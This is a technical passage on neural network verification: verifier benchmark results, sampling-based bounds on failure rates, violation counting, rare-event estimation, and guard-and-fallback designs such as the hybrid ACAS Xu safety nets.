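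- **Contraction:** Every layer shrinks differences between inputs by at least a fixed factor, so the output varies too little to change the class.
- **Exact radius:** A mixed-integer solver computes the smallest change that alters the answer, and the region's radius is then set slightly below it.

The opposed units cause the same problem as the two-unit network in the first section. Interval arithmetic allows both outputs to be 0 at once, so its lower bound on the larger output is 0 instead of γ. A network with many such pairs has many units whose sign is uncertain, and a verifier may have to split on them one by one.

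Two more constructions use attention, the central operation in transformers. In each, either the ranking of the attention scores stays the same throughout the region or one score stays dominant. The last construction uses networks that compute polynomials. The table shows how many cases three of the five verifiers proved within 600 seconds.

| Construction | Cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
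|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed units | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| Paired channels | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| Collapse | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Contraction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 |
| Corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Attention, fixed ranking | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Attention, one dominant score | 18 | 18 | 18 | unsupported |
| Polynomials | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 |

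α,β-CROWN timed out on 32 cases. It ran on a CPU server and would probably have proved more on a GPU. The other two verifiers, Marabou and nnenum, proved 122 and 102, partly because they don't support some of the networks.

No search for counterexamples can settle a true case, meaning one where the property holds. A longer search that still finds nothing makes a violation less probable, but the case stays undecided until some verifier proves it. Marabou claimed to have refuted true cases five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once, mostly because of numerical tolerances.

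A related test found a more dangerous error. When the radius was slightly above the critical one, making the property false, one verifier sometimes reported a proof. It checked a list of possible violations in turn but returned only the result for the last one, so it could discard an earlier violation.

The 22 polynomial cases have a weaker guarantee than the rest. The researchers ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points for an input where the margin is zero. If the search found none, they kept the case and labelled the property true. α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of the 22, so those labels are sound. No verifier proved the other six, so they are best treated as remaining cases.

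### How undecided cases have turned out

Together, the two benchmarks show that an undecided case can be either true or false. They can't show how often ordinary undecided cases are false, because their designers fixed the answers in advance. Competition results give a better idea of that rate, because one tool often settles cases that another leaves undecided.

The first three rows of the table show 2025 results on the main-track benchmarks where α,β-CROWN decided every case and found at least one to be false, apart from SoundnessBench. PyRAT and NeuralSAT entered ten of these benchmarks, and nnenum entered eight. The fourth row shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on 60 hard cases from the six-classifier run described in the first section. The last row shows its 2025 results on vision-transformer cases, from which the proposers had removed those that PGD could refute with 1,000 restarts of 100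 steps.

| Group of cases | Proved | Refuted | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left undecided by PyRAT | 158 | 2 | 0 |
| Left undecided by NeuralSAT | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Left undecided by nnenum | 156 | 35 | 0 |
| Hard cases from the six-classifier run | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers, after PGD | 125 | 0 | 75 |

PyRAT and NeuralSAT each missed only 2 of 829 false cases, so their sensitivity was the same. But 1 per cent of PyRAT's undecided cases were false, compared with 13 per cent of NeuralSAT's. This difference arose entirely because NeuralSAT proved nearly all the true cases, so the two false ones made up a larger share of its undecided cases. As verifiers improve, an undecided case may be more likely to be false, even if fewer cases are undecided. NeuralSAT's percentage is very uncertain, though, because it is based on only 16 undecided cases.

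We can learn little from the first three rows about cases that defeat every tool, because α,β-CROWN could settle every case in those rows. The fourth row is more relevant. Of the 38 hard cases settled there, 29 per cent were false. The false share of the whole group would be 18 per cent if all the cases still undecided were true, and 55 per cent if all were false. For the vision transformers, the corresponding range is from 0 to 38 per cent. An engineer choosing *p* for a new network should probably try several values in this range.

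Following individual cases from one year to the next would be better, but the published totals don't allow this, and some benchmarks draw new cases every year. In the sentence-classification benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases in both 2025 and 2026, yet the number of false ones rose from 647 to 662. The totals are still weak evidence about larger image networks. On the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 100 and refuted 29 in 2025, then proved 127 and refuted 33 in 2026. Most of the increase was in proofs, which suggests that many of the undecided cases had been true.

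### Counting unrefuted cases as proved

When the answer is unknown, the competition gives a tool credit for saying that a property holds unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. In the 2024 scoring that Brix and colleagues describe, which the 2025 rules kept, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that guessed "holds" on every undecided case would gain points on average as long as others refuted fewer than 1 in 16 of its guesses, which is very likely on a benchmark without easy counterexamples.

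Such credit can be misleading, as the 2025 results show. NNV reported that the property held in 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, and it won the benchmark without a penalty when the organisers required counterexamples to violate the property exactly. When they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they scored 19 of these answers as incorrect, and NNV's score fell from 100 to 0. α,β-CROWN had not proved at least 71 of the other 171. NNV's answers may come from a method it includes that gives only probabilistic guarantees on large networks.

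NeuralSAT reported 12 of the SoundnessBench cases as proved and CORA reported 18, although all of the cases are false. Both tools got full credit for these answers under the exact check, probably because the recorded counterexamples fell just short of a violation on the checking machine. With the tolerance, all 30 answers counted as errors.

SobolBox offers the most direct test, because it relies on failed searches when it reports that a property holds. On the sentence classifiers, the exact check accepted 795 of these reports, but 382 of them (48 per cent) counted as errors once the tolerance was applied. The formula gives a similar figure, 50 per cent, for a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a benchmark in which the property is false in 60 per cent of cases.

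## Bounding the failure rate of the undecided part by random sampling

A false case may do little harm in use if its counterexamples lie in a region so small that the system never receives an input from it, while another false case may cause failures every day. The operator therefore needs a failure rate as well as a list of undecided cases. Random sampling can put an upper limit on that rate without settling whether any single case is true.

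### Multiplying two probabilities

The calculation starts from the operational distribution, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. Let *u* be the probability that the next input falls in the undecided part of the input space, and *q* the probability that an input from that part violates the property. Inputs in proved regions can't violate it, so if every input is either in a proved region or in the undecided part,

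P(failure) = u · q.

To bound *q*, an engineer draws *n* inputs independently from the operational distribution, restricted to the undecided part, and checks the property on each. All of them pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If *q* were larger than 1 − a^(1/n), this probability would be below *a*. After *n* draws without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − a that

q ≤ 1 − a^(1/n).

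If n random draws from the undecided part produce no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate *q* is roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence (a = 0.05). For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.001. If an input falls in the undecided part with probability u = 0.01, the probability of a failure on the next input is at most 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. Without the proof, the engineer would have to sample the whole input space and would need about 300,000 draws to reach the same limit, so the proof cuts the number of draws by a factor of 1/u. Unlike the Good-Turing estimates for fuzzers, this bound does not depend on what counts as a behaviour.

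The confidence level means that if *q* is above the limit, at most one campaign in twenty will pass by chance. If one of the 3,000 draws fails, the limit rises to 0.0016 and the engineer has a counterexample. Retraining the network to remove it changes the weights, so the engineer has to redo both the proof and the sampling.

If the inputs are recordings, the proof reduces the number of checks but not the amount of data needed. To get 3,000 draws from the undecided part, the engineer has to collect about 300,000 recordings and discard those in proved regions. Avoiding checks is worthwhile if each one takes an hour of simulation or a human judgement, but not if it takes one run of a small network. If the distribution is given by a formula and the undecided part is a list of boxes, the engineer can draw from the boxes directly.

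### How much probability stays undecided

For most image classifiers, *u* is close to 1. Each robustness case covers a tiny box around one photograph, and a new photograph almost never falls in any of these boxes, even if there are 10,000 of them. The bound is useful where the proofs cover most of the data the system will receive, which is realistic for networks with few inputs.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, measured *u* for nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks whose five inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Their program cuts the input space into boxes. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input lies within its limits. To choose the cuts, the program samples inputs close to the border between safe and unsafe outputs and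 fits a regression tree to them, so that most boxes lie on one side of the border. The bounding method CROWN then tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the program cuts the most probable undecided box again.

The verifier ran for 47 seconds to six and a half minutes per network and left 1.5 to 7.6 per cent of the probability undecided. The table shows three of the nine networks.

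| Network | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 3-1 | 92.3% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| 3-7 | 92.4% | 0.01% | 7.6% |

For network 1-6, 3,000 draws without a failure would limit the failure probability to 0.000015. For network 3-1, at least 2.8 per cent of inputs certainly fail, so sampling the undecided part cannot bring the bound on the total failure probability below that. In general, this bound is the proved-unsafe share plus u · q.

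The undecided share also depends on the tool and the number of inputs. On network 2-9, an older method, ProbStar, left 12 per cent undecided, compared with 4.6 per cent for the new one. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the new method left between 8 and 65 per cent undecided. At 65 per cent, the proof cuts the number of draws by only a third.

A Gaussian distribution extends to infinity, so the program works inside a large box that holds, for example, 99.999 per cent of the probability. The 0.001 per cent outside the box equals the whole bound of 0.00001 in the example above. An engineer has to either count those inputs as undecided and sample them too, or add their full probability to the bound.

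For networks with many inputs, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on hidden units instead of the input range. For each combination of units fixed as on or off, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability that an input has this combination and satisfies the property. It then splits the combination with the widest gap between its limits. These probabilities are easy to compute for Gaussian inputs, but other distributions require numerical integration or random sampling, which makes *u* itself an estimate.

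Using an estimate of *u* does little harm if the engineer allows for its error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded inputs fall in the undecided part. The estimate of *u* is 0.01, and its upper limit at 97.5 per cent confidence is about 0.0122. At the same confidence, 3,000 passes give an upper limit of 0.0012 on *q*. Each limit has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95 per cent confidence. Their product bounds the failure probability at 0.000015, up from 0.00001.

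### When the assumptions fail

An unsound verifier is a much more serious problem. Suppose a bug, or rounding in the deployed network, has invalidated proofs for regions that hold 0.1 per cent of the operational probability, and every input there fails. The true failure probability is then at least 0.001, a hundred times the bound, and sampling only the undecided part cannot reveal it. The engineer could sample the proved part as well, but ruling out a failure probability above 0.00001 there takes about 300,000 draws, which the engineer can avoid only by trusting the verifier.

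The operational distribution may also be wrong or change over time. If no set of inputs becomes more than ten times as likely as the engineer assumed, the failure probability can rise at most tenfold, to 0.0001. But no such factor exists for inputs that the assumed distribution leaves out, such as foggy images when the camera was tested only in clear weather. Unlike the sampling result, the proofs don't depend on the distribution, because they hold for every input in their regions. If only the mix of inputs within the undecided part is in doubt, the engineer can use *u*, which is 0.01, as the bound on the failure probability, because it holds even if every undecided input fails.

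The draws must also be independent. Three thousand video frames from ten car journeys are closer to ten independent draws than to 3,000, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. With ten draws and no failures, the upper bound on *q* is still 0.26.

The bound on *q* applies to accidental failures, not to those caused by an attacker who chooses the input. Random draws have practically no chance of hitting the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench, so a sampling campaign there would find no failures, and the resulting bound would be correct. Someone who knows a counterexample could still cause a failure on every attempt. A system that faces attackers therefore needs a proof or some other defence.

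### Failed attacks and dropped timeouts

The steps of a gradient attack are not independent draws from the operational distribution, so they cannot be counted towards n in the formula, even if the attack runs the network 100,000 times on one case without finding a violation. On the one-input classifier from the section on gradient attacks, PGD gets stuck at x = −1. If 10,000 steps without a violation were counted, the formula would give *q* an upper bound of 0.0003. But *q* is 0.08 if all inputs are equally likely, because 8 per cent of the region violates the property.

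Failed attack runs can bound *q* if the attack draws each starting point from the operational distribution and checks the network there before it moves. Each run is then at least as likely to find a failure as a plain draw, so *k* failed runs bound *q* at least as tightly as *k* plain draws that find no failure. A thousand restarts of 100 steps each count as a thousand draws. However, most attacks choose their starting points uniformly, and real inputs rarely follow a uniform distribution, so failed runs usually don't give this bound.

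The engineer must also decide which cases to include before taking the draws. Suppose 1,000 equally likely cases each have a *q* of 0.01, and the engineer takes three draws in each. About 30 cases show a failure, and the engineer removes them as refuted. *q* is still 0.01 in each of the other 970, but their 2,910 draws contain no failures and so seem to limit it to 0.001. A valid limit would require fresh draws from those 970 cases.

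Leaving timeouts out of a reported rate is a related mistake. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce what the whole network does. They used α,β-CROWN to check whether each circuit still matched the network when the input changed slightly, and reported rates only for checks that reached a verdict. Timeouts made up 1 to 1.6 per cent of the checks on three image datasets and 5 per cent on TaxiNet, a network that guides aircraft on the ground. On TaxiNet, 9.5 per cent of the circuits found by ordinary sampling passed. That is about 9 of every 95 checks that reached a verdict, so the rate over all 100 lies between 9 and 14 per cent. The paper's conclusion that circuits found by sampling are fragile holds anywhere in that range.

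When there are more timeouts, leaving them out can hide a real difference between networks. In the 60,000-case run from the first section, dropping them raises the share of proved cases from 66.0 to 70.7 per cent for the narrower network and from 60.3 to 70.4 per cent for the wider one, so the two look equally robust. Dropping them would be right only if the property held as often in the undecided cases as in the decided ones. Cases time out because they are hard, and the previous section showed that the share of false cases can be quite different among hard cases.

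### Measuring how much of a region violates the property

Some methods measure the share of a region that violates the property instead of bounding it by sampling. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the region that violate the property, after rounding inputs to a fixed number of digits. To count violations exactly, the program calls a verifier twice, once to check whether the region contains a violation and once to check whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If the region contains both, the program cuts it in half and repeats the calls on each half. When every piece contains only one kind of input, the program adds up the inputs in the violating pieces.

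This counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, which is usually much harder than finding one. The exact count took between three and four hours for small networks with two inputs, and had not finished after 24 hours with five inputs.

The same paper presents CountingProVe, which counts only a small piece of the region and scales up the result:

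1. Sample some violations and cut the region so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Choose one side by the toss of a coin and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count.
4. Multiply the count by 2 for every cut, then by 2^(−β), where β is a small safety factor.

Suppose three cuts leave a piece with 120 violations. The estimate for the whole region is 8 × 120 = 960, and multiplying by 2^(−β) with β = 0.02 reduces it to 947. Any given violation is still in the piece after *s* coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), so the estimate before the reduction is correct on average, however unevenly the cuts divide the violations. By Markov's inequality, that estimate exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^(−β), so the reduced estimate from one run exceeds the true count with at most that probability. The program takes the lowest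 estimate from *t* runs, which is too high only if all of them are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the probability of this is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

A second approach, ε-ProVe, also shows where the safe inputs are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, draw 3,500 random inputs from a box. The program labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property and unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it cuts the box in half. The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. After *n* draws without a violation, at least a share *R* of the box is safe with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. This is the bound from the start of this section with R = 1 − q.

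With many boxes, some labels will be wrong by chance, so each one needs higher confidence. For *m* boxes to be correct together with confidence α, the number of draws per box must be at least

n = ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

With R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, a single box needs 1,379 draws and 10,000 boxes need about 3,220 each. The correction is modest because *n* grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

The two methods and plain sampling can be compared on collision-avoidance network 2-1, for a property about a distant and much slower aircraft.

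| Method | Violating share of the region | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe | between 0.45% and 5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ε-ProVe | at most 3.0% | 27 seconds |
| One million random inputs | 0.75% | 0.6 seconds |

The figure for ε-ProVe adds the 2.5 per cent that it did not label safe to the 0.5 per cent that may violate the property inside boxes it did label safe. The times come from different computers, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The random error in the last row is only about 0.02 percentage points, so for a rate near 1 per cent plain sampling gives a much more precise answer almost at once. Counting with a verifier is worth the extra computing time mainly when violations are too rare to turn up in a sample or when somebody needs an exact number.

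A box that ε-ProVe labels safe may still contain violations. On the narrow dip from the section on handovers, 3,500 uniform draws have a 53 per cent chance of missing every violation, and the program would then label the whole domain safe. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the violations fill far less than 0.5 per cent of the domain. The labels are more useful as a guide to where a proof might succeed. On network 3-3, ε-ProVe labelled the entire region safe in 0.4 seconds, and the verifier VeriNet then confirmed that it was safe.

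All these rates are calculated as if every input in the region were equally likely. A violation rate of 2.35 per cent, CountingProVe's lower limit for network 2-7, is therefore not the probability of a wrong instruction in flight. To get that probability, the engineer would have to weight each box by its operational probability, as Li and colleagues do.

Conformal methods also give a guarantee from random draws. Suppose an engineer computes the margin on 3,000 random inputs and records the lowest value. One more draw is as likely as any of the others to be the lowest of all 3,001, so the probability that it falls below the recorded value is at most 1/3,001, or 0.00033. This bound holds for any network and any distribution, provided all the draws come from the same source. The probability is an average over possible sampling campaigns, and it can be higher for an unlucky campaign. The earlier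 limit of 0.001 holds for 95 per cent of campaigns.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a probabilistic method of this kind in the verifier NNV. If such a method reports that a property holds, the case should stay in the undecided part, with a limit on *q*. Moving it to the proved part would set *q* to zero, which no sample can justify.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If *q* is one in 100 million, an engineer needs 100 million draws to see one failure on average. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. For margin levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0,

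P(h ≤ 0) = P(h ≤ L₁) · P(h ≤ L₂ | h ≤ L₁) · … · P(h ≤ 0 | h ≤ L_{K−1}).

The algorithm draws, say, 1,000 inputs and sets L₁ so that a tenth of them have margins at or below it. It copies those 100 at random until it has 1,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin above L₁. It uses the new set to choose L₂ in the same way, and repeats the process until a level reaches zero. A violation probability of 10⁻⁸ requires eight levels, each keeping a tenth of the inputs. With 100 random steps per copy, the network runs about 700,000 times. To apply the method to an undecided part, the engineer draws the initial inputs from that part and multiplies the result by *u*.

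*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that splitting handles many inputs better than methods that fit an explicit probability distribution to the failures, and that researchers have used it on driving policies with many parameters. Splitting also produces counterexamples.

If the property is true, the levels would keep approaching zero forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate drops below a chosen threshold and return an estimate of zero. That zero means the failure rate is probably below the threshold. The estimate can also be too low, because the method finds only violations that it can reach through inputs with progressively lower margins. On the narrow dip, nearly every draw has a margin of exactly 1, so these draws are all equally close to failure and the first level can't rule anything out.

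Extreme-value methods extrapolate from the most extreme results in a sample. The best-known example for networks is the CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018 to estimate the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. If the margin at the original input is *h* and no gradient in the surrounding region is steeper than *L*, no change smaller than *h*/*L* can alter the answer. Nobody knows *L* exactly, so CLEVER samples many random points in batches, records the steepest gradient in each batch, fits these maxima with a distribution that has an upper limit, and uses that limit in place of *L*.

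Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that an estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold. If the network masks its gradients, the sampled slopes are too shallow and the score overestimates the change needed to alter the answer. The narrow dip has the same effect. Its slope is 1,100 in 0.2 per cent of the domain and zero elsewhere, so there is a 37 per cent chance that 500 random points all miss the steep part. The estimate of *L* is then zero, which implies that no change to the input could alter the answer.

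*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER works on the network's raw scores, so an overconfident final layer doesn't flatten the gradients, and that its many random points will probably include some outside a locally masked area. It concedes that a layer without a useful gradient, such as one that rounds pixel values, is still a concern. This answers part of the objection about masking but doesn't address the point about bounds. Webb and colleagues also note that the CLEVER score is often larger than a change already known to alter the network's answer, so it has been wrong in practice.

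Extrapolation has worked better as a forecast. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test whether a language model will misbehave when millions of people use it. For each test prompt, they estimate *p*, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be far too small for the behaviour to show up in ordinary testing. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and find that the highest scores rise predictably with the number of prompts.

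Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a *p* of one in a million, which gives a score of −2.63. Suppose also that the highest score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in prompts. The highest score among a million prompts would then be −1.13, so the worst prompt would cause the behaviour about 5 per cent of the time. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as in the test.

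This method needs a graded signal that worsens before anything fails. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so *p* is 0 or 1 and the margin would have to serve as the signal. The forecast also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test and that the trend continues. The method is a good way to decide where to look for failures, but it gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

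### Prior evidence and very low failure rates

Aviation often requires failure rates of around one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such a rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula from the start of this section requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Combining several independently written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they rarely fail together takes just as much testing.

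Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an engineer begins by treating all values of *q* as equally likely. After *n* draws without a failure, the probability that the next *m* also pass is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 passes, the chance that the next 3,000 draws all pass is 3,001/6,001, or almost exactly one half. With u = 0.01, those 3,000 draws correspond to about 300,000 uses of the system. A long record without failures therefore supports confidence for about the same number of further draws, and the engineer needs evidence from before the test to claim much more.

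Conservative Bayesian inference adds such evidence while assuming as little as possible. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo start from the probability θ that the software has no faults at all. If it does have faults, they assume nothing about how often it fails and use the value that gives the worst prediction. Applied to an undecided part, θ is the probability that it contains no violation. After *n* passes, the probability that the next *m* draws also pass is

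( θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ ) / ( θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ ).

With θ = 0.9 and n = m = 3,000, the worst possible *q* is about 0.00024, which gives a 97 per cent probability of no failure in the next 3,000 draws, compared with 50 per cent before. This *q* is the worst because a larger one would probably have caused a failure already, and a smaller one is less likely to cause one soon. For a single further draw, the probability of a failure is at most 0.000013, or 0.00000013 after multiplying by u = 0.01.

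*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to neural networks, with verification and earlier development work as the prior evidence. The approach's weak point is θ, which can be very small when many cases remain. In an example from the previous section, each of 820 remaining cases had a 0.024 probability of being false. If the cases are independent, the probability that none is false is about two in a billion, and with a θ that small the method gives no useful limit. The method therefore suits one property over one region much better than a long list of cases.

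The kind of prior evidence also matters. If an engineer is 90 per cent sure that there is no violation at all, 3,000 passes raise the confidence that *q* is at most 0.001 to 99.5 per cent. If the engineer is 90 per cent sure only that *q* is at most 0.001, the confidence stays at 90 per cent in the worst case, where *q* is either exactly 0.001 or slightly above it, because no realistic number of draws can distinguish the two.

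For a small network with an automatic check, the number of draws is no longer the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described. Three billion draws would take half an hour at the speed in the table above, a million every 0.6 seconds. The difficulty is knowing the operational distribution well enough. A kind of input that occurs once in 100 million uses will almost certainly be missing from a million recorded uses, and from any distribution fitted to them. If the network fails on that kind of input every time, its failure rate is ten times the target of one in a billion, even if all three billion draws passed.

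## Choosing what to do with cases neither proved nor refuted

If some cases still have no verdict after the searches, an engineer can put more effort into proof, change the network, restrict the inputs it receives, add a guard that sends undecided inputs to a trusted fallback, or accept the remaining cases with a stated bound. The choice depends mainly on how many cases remain, how much harm a violation would do and whether a trusted fallback exists.

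### More proof, new weights or fewer inputs

Running the verifier longer is worthwhile when few cases remain and it is still making progress on them. If the lowest bound rose from −0.5 to −0.1 in the last hour, another hour may finish the case. If the bound has hardly moved, a newer verifier is more likely to help than a longer run. Verifiers improve from year to year, so it makes sense to save undecided cases and rerun them with each release.

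When hundreds of cases remain, retraining may help more than long searches. In the BaB-Attack experiment, the two classifiers trained for provable robustness left almost no hard cases. Even a small repair to the weights means redoing every proof, search and sample, so it is better to retrain before starting the long searches.

Narrowing the inputs works if the system can do without some of them. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to a fixed grid before it reaches the network. If there are few input variables, a program can then check the property without a verifier by running the network on every grid point. In the narrow dip example from the section on handovers, rounding *x* to the nearest 0.002 leaves 501 possible inputs. The dip lies between the neighbouring grid points 0.5 and 0.502, so the margin is 1 at every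 grid point and the property holds for the system with rounding. However, the network now responds to a slightly wrong input, so the system may give the wrong command where the right one changes between two grid points.

Accepting the undecided cases is reasonable when a failure does limited harm, nobody is likely to attack the system, and the bound *u* · *q* from the previous section is below the failure rate the operator can tolerate. The operator also needs to keep checking that the inputs the system receives still resemble those used to derive the bound.

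### Guards and fallbacks

A guard is a small program that decides, for each input, whether the system uses the network. Let *V* be the part of the input space where the verifier has proved the property. The guarded system computes

g(x) = f(x) if x is in V, and t(x) otherwise,

where *f* is the network and *t* the fallback. In the dip example, *V* is everything outside the open cell from 0.5 to 0.50390625, so the guard needs two comparisons. With uniform inputs, the fallback runs 0.4 per cent of the time. The network still has its counterexamples around 0.501, but the system never uses it there.

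The undecided case then doesn't need to be settled. The guarded system has the property if the proofs hold for the deployed arithmetic, the guard never sends an input outside *V* to the network, and the fallback has the property everywhere outside *V*. Ordinary software verification can usually check a guard made of a few comparisons. The fallback may be harder to get right. An engineer can check a lookup table entry by entry, but braking to a standstill is a poor fallback for a car on a motorway. In a closed loop, the engineer also has to check the switching, because alternating between two controllers can produce behaviour that neither produces alone.

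The guard can store either the open boxes or the proved ones. If it stores the open boxes and loses an entry, an undecided input goes to the network. If it stores the proved boxes, a lost entry only sends one more input to the fallback, but the list of proved boxes is usually much longer. In both designs, inputs outside the whole domain should go to the fallback.

Proved boxes cover almost no camera images, so the fallback would handle nearly all of them. The alternative is run time assurance, in which a monitor checks the output of a controller that is hard to verify and intervenes when necessary. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. The monitor needs no proof about the network, but someone still has to verify the monitor. One of the paper's examples,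 Auto GCAS, keeps aircraft from flying into the ground and contains no neural network. Part-X found violations in a simulated F-16 with a system of this kind.

### The hybrid version of ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance networks used throughout the verification literature imitate ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu either reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original system looks up these advisories in tables that take up about 4 GB, too much for most avionics hardware. The networks need far less memory but sometimes give a different advisory from the tables.

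Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep the networks and store only the parts of the tables where the networks might be wrong. They build the hybrid as follows:

1. Cut the input space into boxes whose edges are the input values listed in the table.
2. For each box, collect the advisories that the table gives at its corners.
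3. Try to prove that the network gives only advisories from this set anywhere in the box.
4. Store every box without such a proof, with its part of the table. This store is called the safety net.
5. In flight, check whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

Refuted and undecided boxes get the same treatment. The verifier DeepPoly, which computes fast but loose bounds, took about 15 minutes for each of three network designs. Reluplex and another exact tool, Planet, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. DeepPoly did well where the costs of the possible advisories were far apart. The undecided boxes were mostly those where the system orders a turn, which are the encounters that matter most.

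The proof is narrower than the description of the system suggests. Damour and colleagues fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. Letting the speeds vary raises the number to 36.8 million, 121 times as many. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case because slower aircraft get similar advisories, which gives reason to expect agreement at other speeds but doesn't prove it. At the same rate, the exact tools would take between 242 and 318 days to cover every combination of speeds on the same hardware.

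The guarantee also varies between boxes. In 87 per cent of them, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a proof means that the network gives that advisory throughout the box. In the others, a proof means only that the network gives one of the corner advisories at each point.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the safety net's size as 162 kB for one design and 39 kB for another, compared with 122 and 218 MB for the networks. Storing a box's two corners takes 24 bytes, so 162 kB has room for 6,750 boxes, or 2.2 per cent of the total. The network would then handle about 98 per cent of boxes in the first design and more than 99 per cent in the second. Damour and colleagues instead give about 4 kB for each design, which would make the network's share even higher.

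The network sizes are also puzzling. The first design has six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters, so 45 such networks need only 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter. The 122 MB figure may include something besides the parameters. By any of these figures, the hybrid for fixed speeds is far smaller than the 4 GB table.

### A larger fallback and a better network

Christensen and colleagues built a newer version for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They dropped the verifier and ran the networks on every grid point of the original tables, storing each point where the advisory was wrong.

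| System | Grid points | Networks (MiB) | Fallback table (MiB) | Points the networks get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, 40 networks | 2.2 million | 3.22 | 1.54 | 99.65% |
| Climbs and descents, 9 networks | 36.5 million | 1.44 | 221.40 | 97.77% |

Both fit into the 512 MB of a recent flight computer, and an answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. Most of the second table is overhead from its storage format, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce that whole system to about 20 MiB.

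Better training leaves fewer points to store in the fallback. On small networks, training to predict only the best advisory, rather than the scores of all advisories, cut the share of stored points to a tenth or less. Each network was trained five times and the best result was kept. The program checks every grid point of the network it keeps, so this selection does no harm here, although it could bias a statistical estimate.

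The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate, so the two can disagree between points. The earlier method doesn't have this gap because it proves agreement over whole boxes.

It is also doubtful that the fallback would stay small in a full system. Christensen and colleagues put the full ACAS Xu at about 1.2 billion states per network, compared with 53,792 in their simplified one, and warn that a production version would be considerably larger. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35 per cent of the points, each of the 40 tables would hold 4.2 million points. With five inputs, a point takes 21 bytes in the compact format, so the tables together would need about 3.5 GB, nearly as much as the original. This estimate is rough, since the error rate could differ and tighter packing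 would save space, but it shows that networks correct at 99.65 per cent of points can still need a very large fallback.

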